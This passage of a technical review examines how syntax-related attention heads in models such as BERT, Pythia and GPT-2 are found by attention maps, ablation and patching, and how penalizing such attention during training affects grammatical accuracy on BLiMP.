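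No single head was a bottleneck for any of the transformations, whereas one head carries most of the agreement signal in Pythia 1B. Agreement needs only one piece of information, the subject's number, but forming a passive means reordering the sentence and changing the verb, which a single head is unlikely to handle alone. The difference in method may also matter, because zeroing a head tests everything it contributes, while patching tests only the part that differs between two sentences.

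### Would attention maps have found the same heads?

No study seems to have ranked all of a model's heads by both attention accuracy and patching effect for the same grammatical relation. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, cites both BERT's syntax heads and Gemma's agreement mechanism as evidence that language models process some syntax in a nearly discrete way, but doesn't compare how researchers found them.

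In Gemma 2B, the most important agreement head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while the weaker head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun. Someone looking for a subject head on an attention map would probably have chosen the weaker one. Accounting for the size of the value vectors wouldn't have helped, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà's maps already include the heads' values and outputs. A likely explanation is that the subject's grammatical number is no longer represented only at the subject. Their patching results show that information from the subject, "executive", has reached "that" and "embarrassed" by the middle layers, so a head can pick it up without attending to the subject itself.

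The usual scoring would also miss agreement heads because it gives credit for a subject relation only when the attention is between the subject and the verb, which is too late to affect the choice of verb form. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model needs the subject's number at "cabinet", where it predicts the verb. A head that attends from "cabinet" to "keys" would look like a head for nominal modifiers, because that is the dependency relation between the two nouns. In "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", attention from "manager" to "executive" would be scored as an error, since "manager" is the object of "embarrassed".

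Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, come closest to a direct comparison. They patched heads in six models and 29 languages, using prompts that name a verb and ask for its present tense after a pronoun, such as "they". For each condition, they took the 20 heads with the largest effects and measured their attention just before the verb ending. On average, these heads gave the pronoun only about 29% of their attention in languages whose verbs change with the subject, and 18% in languages whose verbs don't, such as Chinese and Swedish.

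The heads that matter for agreement attend more to the subject, but most of their attention goes elsewhere. The 29% is an average, so a few of these heads could still attend almost entirely to the pronoun. Because the pronoun comes directly before the verb in these prompts, even a high percentage could reflect position rather than grammar.

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found mixed attention patterns in 12 GPT-2 Small heads chosen for their effect on agreement. Some attended strongly to the subject, some spread their attention widely, and others mostly attended to the same word or ignored changes in the subject. Many of the later heads attended to the first word, which is also the subject in sentences such as "Alice walks". Because the first token is the usual attention sink in decoders, the attention maps can't show whether these heads attended to that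 word as the subject or as a sink.

The two approaches can agree on other tasks. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) used patching to find heads that select the list items meeting a condition, and the combined attention of these heads did fall on the right items. An attention map is therefore a reasonable place to start, but the Gemma result shows that it can miss the most important head.

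### What the chosen sentences leave out

A mechanism that works for one template may be only a small part of what the model uses in ordinary text. On sentences with one singular name, Africa's 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the whole model. For sentences that combined plural subjects, negation and other complications, the set grew to 125 of the model's 144 heads and still reached only 80%, compared with 100% for the whole model. Africa added heads one at a time and left out the feed-forward blocks, so a better search might have found a smaller set. Still, the first result alone would have made the mechanism look more compact than it is. Yao and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences, which eases this concern, but they had only 80 of them.

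Backup heads are a problem for patching as well as ablation. The list-processing study found that patching one head often failed to change the model's answer because other heads counteracted the patch.

Which heads appear important for agreement depends partly on the contrast researchers choose, even within one language, and on what they measure. Gidi and colleagues found that the important heads in English were more like those in languages such as Spanish when the contrast involved a verb ending in "-s" than when the verb stayed the same. The important heads were also more similar across languages when the researchers measured the shift from the wrong verb form to the right one than when they measured only the rise in the right form.

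A deeper problem is that a head can carry the subject's number without identifying the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so a head that copied the first noun's number would pass the test without representing the subject relation. Sentences such as "Behind the doors, the key is" would distinguish the two, because the first noun and the subject differ in number. Steering in Gemma doesn't show how the model selects the noun, because it changes the number directly and bypasses that step.

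At the end of training, Pythia 1B's errors on Yao and colleagues' sentences occurred when the other noun differed in number from the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that such errors may mean models rely on more specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general agreement rule. But people make similar mistakes, so errors alone don't show that a model has no representation of the subject.

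Patching with a number contrast is also a poor way to find the part of the model that identifies the subject. "Key" and "keys" have the same grammatical role in the two sentences, so a head that marked this role but not number would have nearly the same output in both. Swapping those outputs would have no effect, even if the head were important.

Pythia 1B may contain heads of this kind. Strengthening its three filler-gap heads improved agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb. But when Yao and colleagues patched the subject's number at the last word, those heads had negligible effects. The heads might help the model keep track of which noun the verb belongs to, while the head in layer 13 carries that noun's number. They might also act at earlier words, where Yao and colleagues did not patch individual heads. Patching pairs of sentences in which the nouns keep their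 number but swap grammatical roles would help to test the first explanation.

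## Syntax heads during training and across models

Ablation and patching both start from a trained model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a 2023 study of BERT's training, argues that this limits what either method can establish.

Someone who only observes a finished model may find a by-product of training that does nothing. Interventions are better evidence, but removing a head can hurt a model's performance even if the model no longer uses it. The researchers compare such a head to the human tailbone. The model may have relied on it early in training and then developed another method, while other components are still adjusted to its output, if only to cancel it out. Neither approach can show whether the model needed the head to learn grammar.

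### Agreement moves between heads

In the fully trained Pythia 1B, one head in layer 13 carries most of the signal for subject-verb agreement. But when Yao and colleagues patched earlier checkpoints, they found that the model had learned agreement without that head.

After 512 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia 1B still preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, it chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair 99% of the time, and two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the signal. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had overtaken them. Feed-forward neurons that had worked with one of the layer-15 heads gradually switched to the layer-13 head. Accuracy stayed high during this shift and ended at 94.8%.

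Yao and colleagues also tracked ten training runs of the smaller Pythia 410M, each with a different random seed. In every run, the set of three leading heads at step 2,000 differed from the set at the end.

A list of syntax heads therefore describes a model at one point in training. A model might still need *some* syntax head to learn agreement, but researchers have to intervene in training to test that.

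### A jump in attention structure, then a jump in grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* trained the smaller version of BERT from scratch three times, with different random seeds, on Wikipedia and books. At checkpoints during training, it measured syntactic attention structure (SAS) and accuracy on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. SAS is a model's overall tendency to have heads that specialize in grammatical relations. The paper measured it with the usual best-head score, which picks the most accurate head for each relation.

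SAS rose sharply at around step 20,000 and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both rises coincided with a steep drop in the loss (the model's error in guessing masked words) that lasted until about step 30,000.

The researchers dated each jump by looking for the point where a score *f* accelerated most:

$$\text{break} = \arg\max_t \; \bigl[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

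Suppose a score is 10 at step 15,000, 12 at step 20,000 and 40 at step 25,000. With $\Delta$ = 5,000, the second difference at step 20,000 is (40 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 26.

SAS jumped first in all three runs. The jumps also appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the average attention weight on related words, so they don't come from counting only the top choice. However, accuracy on some BLiMP tests fell when SAS rose, which the BLiMP average hides. Five other BERT runs with public checkpoints showed both increases within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which came first.

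The order of events is weak evidence of a cause, because something else, such as better word vectors, could have improved the heads first and the grammar a little later.

### Rewarding and penalizing attention between related words

To test for a causal link, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ji}$$

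The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser linked, and each maximum is over all the heads in the model. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between related words, and a negative one rewards it.

In the invented weights for "The dog buried a femur", one head gave 0.70 from "femur" to "buried" and 0.25 in the other direction. If no other head gives more, $\gamma$ is 0.95 for this pair, and with $\lambda$ = 0.001 the pair adds 0.00095 to the loss. A passage of 512 tokens might contain 400 such links, which would add 0.38 if $\gamma$ were 0.95 for each. That is a large addition when the ordinary loss ends up below 2. The model can't avoid the penalty by moving a link to a different head, because the penalty uses the maximum across all heads.

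The table shows averages over three runs of each kind. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

| Training | Steps | Loss | BLiMP (%) | GLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| SAS rewarded throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| SAS penalized throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
| SAS penalized for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |
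| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 | 75 | 74 |
| SAS rewarded throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 77 | 63 |
| SAS penalized throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 62 | 73 |
| SAS penalized for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 76 | 75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither SAS nor BLiMP showed a clear jump. The researchers concluded that SAS is necessary for learning complex grammar. That conclusion is a little strong, since the penalized models still beat the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to handle some of the grammar. But after 300,000 steps, the penalized model's lead over guessing was only about half of ordinary BERT's.

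Rewarding SAS sped up early learning but left the model much worse at predicting masked words and on GLUE. The model's two-point lead on BLiMP at 300,000 steps was well within the margin of error, so it isn't clear that rewarding SAS improved its grammar.

Models that had the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps developed SAS sooner and more strongly once the researchers removed it. At 100,000 steps their loss was slightly lower than ordinary BERT's, but by 300,000 steps the difference had disappeared. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty at around step 6,000, and when they kept it longer, SAS never jumped.

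### What else the penalty blocks

The penalty applies to all attention between grammatically linked words, whatever the model uses it for. To guess the missing word in "the bird builds ugly ___", BERT needs information about "builds" and "ugly", partly for their meaning, and both are grammatically linked to the missing word. So the penalty may have harmed grammar by withholding useful information in general, rather than by removing anything specifically syntactic.

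The study did not run the natural control, an equal penalty on unrelated words. This control would penalize as many unlinked word pairs as there are links, at the same distances, and test whether BLiMP accuracy falls as far. The researchers accept that their penalty might have affected some other factor, but they argue that it is narrowly targeted and that whatever it removed must at least be closely associated with SAS. They also note that when a brief early penalty shifted the jump in SAS, the jump in BLiMP accuracy still came after it. However, a common cause of both jumps could produce the same pattern.

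Their results partly answer this objection. After 300,000 steps, the penalized model had almost the same loss as ordinary BERT had after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77) and nearly the same GLUE score (73% and 74%), but its BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. Two models that are equally good at guessing words can therefore differ a lot in grammar, which is hard to explain if the penalty only made the model worse overall. The models with rewarded SAS also support this conclusion, because their loss was far higher but their grammar was no worse. There were only three runs of each kind, and the standard error on the 62% is five points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

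This comparison doesn't rule out that the penalty mainly suppressed attention to nearby words. A head that always attends to the previous word, like the one Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2, would incur the penalty nearly half the time, even though it isn't sensitive to grammar. Many BLiMP tests depend on words that are close together, so losing such heads could hurt BLiMP more than GLUE.

Evidence suggests that the penalty had this effect. In the penalized model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The loss also began to fall steeply much earlier, at about step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to an "alternative strategy" that competes with SAS. To identify this strategy, they masked one word in text fragments of different lengths. The penalized model improved first on the longest fragments and later on the shorter ones. They suggest that the model relied on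 the meaning of words across a long stretch of text instead of on local structure, though they admit that attention weights are weak evidence for this.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that BERT needs direct attention between related words, or something that accompanies it, to learn grammar well. But it doesn't show whether BERT needs syntax heads or just heads that attend locally. Penalizing attention between unrelated neighbours would distinguish these possibilities.

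### The same penalty in decoders

Aoyama and Wilcox looked for the same sequence in decoders. They trained small GPT-2-type models with up to two layers and also used public Pythia checkpoints. They used the first checkpoint at which the best-head score passed a fixed threshold, rather than the point of greatest acceleration, because the threshold is less sensitive to small fluctuations.

In Pythia, the score passed the threshold after about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply immediately afterwards. The order is less clear in GPT-2. BLiMP accuracy was already rising after 4 million tokens, stopped rising between 32 and 64 million, when SAS emerged, and then rose again. Models must therefore be able to learn some of what BLiMP measures without syntax heads.

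The Pythia results fit well with those of Yao and colleagues. A Pythia training step covers about 2 million tokens, so 512 million tokens is roughly step 250. Pythia 410M, which both studies used, learned agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. SAS came before agreement here too, although the two studies measured different things.

Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with the SAS penalty at two strengths. The best-head score fell to almost zero by the end of training. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger penalty. This extends the BERT result to decoders, but it has the same weakness, because a stronger penalty would also damage the model more in general.

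A score near zero is odd, because even the random-weight BERT that Htut and colleagues tested picked out some direct objects. To score that low, the penalized heads must avoid related words, either by attending to distant tokens or by somehow identifying the related words and attending elsewhere. In the second case the model would still be computing syntax, but attention maps would no longer show it.

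They nearly ran a useful control. In separate models, they penalized copying attention, in which a head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If these models had still done well on BLiMP, we could rule out that any large interference with attention lowers BLiMP accuracy. But they report only that these models made less use of earlier context, and give no BLiMP results for them.

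### Reading times are not grammar

Aoyama and Wilcox's main interest was in how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. People tend to read improbable words more slowly, so the researchers compared two statistical models of reading time, with and without the language model's probabilities:

$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with probabilities}} - LL_{\text{without}}$$

*LL* is the log-likelihood of the reading times, and a larger difference means the language model fits human reading better. On three of four reading datasets, this fit peaked around the time SAS emerged and then levelled off or declined.

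Removing heads with high syntax scores tended to improve the fit in GPT-2, but this is weak evidence that those heads caused the decline. Of all the checkpoints, including Pythia's, more than half showed no significant correlation between a head's score and the effect of removing it. The researchers calculated 200 correlations, half of them for copying heads, and about ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The two-layer GPT-2 model has only 16 heads, so each of its correlations uses only 16 data points.

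Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that the emergence of SAS changes how the model learns afterwards, and that individual heads don't explain the decline. In support of this, models with the SAS penalty generally fit reading times better at the end of training than the ordinary model did.

Those same models did worse on BLiMP, so a head's effect on the fit to reading times is a poor guide to its role in grammar.

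### Attention when grammar generalizes

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tracked attention even earlier, during the first 2,000 training steps. They used decoders with 35 to 130 million parameters and five kinds of BLiMP sentence. They divided the test sentences by whether the critical phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text.

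Their 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps before they did on the other phrases. Random splits of the same size seldom produced such a delay. So the models seem to have learned particular word sequences first and more general patterns later. This would help explain how BLiMP accuracy in GPT-2 could start rising before SAS emerged.

Over the same period, attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form (from "sketch" to "this", for example) increased in a small number of heads. The heads differed between constructions, with the largest increase in an early layer for determiners and in later layers for subject-verb agreement.

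But in a decoder, "sketch" can attend to "this" only after the model has predicted "sketch", so the growing attention can't be what makes the model prefer the right form. It may still be a sign that the model is learning the relation.

### Changing the text instead of the attention

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* kept the training objective the same and changed the language. It trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on versions with modified function words (determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries). One version moved many of these words away from the edges of phrases, producing sentences such as "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden". Each model was tested on BLiMP sentences with the same changes as its training text.

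They also looked for heads that attend to function words. For each category of BLiMP sentence, they found the head whose strongest attention most often involved a function word. They used entropy to measure how widely these top heads were spread across the model. An entropy of 2.74 bits is equivalent to sharing the categories equally among about seven heads, and 4.02 bits among about 16.

| Function words in the training text | BLiMP (%) | Spread of top heads (bits) |
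|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 72.7 | 2.74 |
| Only five different words | 70.9 | 2.87 |
| Ten invented variants of each word | 69.7 | 3.53 |
| Moved away from phrase edges | 69.7 | 4.02 |
| Chosen by the next word | 67.4 | 3.60 |
| Chosen at random | 67.0 | 3.64 |
| None | 60.7 | not measured |

The model trained on natural English had the best grammar and, on average, the most concentrated heads. The researchers suggest that the two are linked, but the pattern isn't consistent. Moving function words away from phrase edges spread the heads out the most, yet lowered the BLiMP score by only three points.

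The results behind these averages also varied widely across the three random seeds. For natural English, the spread was 2.47, 2.05 and 3.71 bits. With the third seed, three of the five altered languages produced more concentrated heads than natural English did. Training on ordinary text therefore does not reliably produce concentrated function-word heads.

The measure isn't a strict test of syntax either, because it credits a head whenever its strongest attention involves any function word, whether or not that word is the correct parent or dependent. Some heads may score well because many sentences begin with "the" or "a" and the first token is often the attention sink in a decoder.

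The researchers also deleted the function words from the test sentences. The model trained on natural English lost the most accuracy, and the models trained on text whose function words were chosen at random or based on the next word lost the least. So a model trained on natural English learns to use function words. But the concentrated heads may not be how it uses them, because changing the training text could have affected the heads and the model's grammar separately. The SAS penalty acts directly on attention, so it is the better test of what heads contribute, despite its missing control.

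### Do higher syntax scores go with better grammar?

If syntax heads are important for grammar, we might expect models with higher syntax scores to do better on grammar tests. The researchers behind *Sudden Drops in the Loss* checked this in 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They found no significant correlation between the best-head score and BLiMP accuracy. (They report an *R*² of −317. A straight line fitted to the data in the usual way can't produce a negative value, so this number is hard to interpret.)

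This can be true even if SAS is necessary, as they concluded, because all 25 models had developed SAS. If BERT needs only a certain amount of it to learn grammar, differences above that level wouldn't matter. The models with rewarded SAS support this reading, because their BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before SAS had finished rising, and the additional SAS brought no clear gain.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* covers a much wider range of models: 32 encoders, decoders and models that combine the two, with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on the models' hidden states, not on their attention weights, so the results don't directly concern syntax heads. They used three probes. One was the structural probe, which learns distances in the parse tree, and another was a more constrained version of it. The third learned to pick out each word's parent. For each probe, they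 fitted a line to the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{attachment score}$$

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Constrained structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Parent word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a ten-point higher attachment score had, on average, 1.3 points higher accuracy on BLiMP. The relationship isn't statistically significant and accounts for about 5% of the differences between models. But the estimate is imprecise because there are only 32 models. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship remains possible.

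The results for particular constructions are more surprising. The slopes for subject-verb agreement were −0.11, −0.12 and −0.21, and those for filler-gap sentences were also slightly negative, but none differed significantly from zero. The only significant relationship was for words such as "himself" that must match an earlier noun, where the two structural probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation.

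The researchers are wary of that exception. They had also trained a control probe to recover similarities in meaning between words of the same part of speech, which shouldn't require syntax. The control probe's score still significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation could easily be spurious. However, adding that score to the analysis barely changed the slope for words like "himself", so the control doesn't account for that result.

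They then checked individual sentences from some of the hardest agreement and filler-gap tests to see whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four tests, the two outcomes disagreed 40% to 60% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

The results may be weak partly because the 32 models differ in size, training data and design, all of which affect BLiMP accuracy. The 25 BERT seeds avoid this problem, but they are so alike that there may be little variation to explain. Neither comparison includes models that lack syntactic structure, where the training experiments found the large effects. A more informative test would use penalties of many different strengths, to see whether grammatical performance declines steadily with SAS or only once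 SAS falls below some level. Aoyama and Wilcox tested two strengths, which is too few to distinguish between these possibilities.
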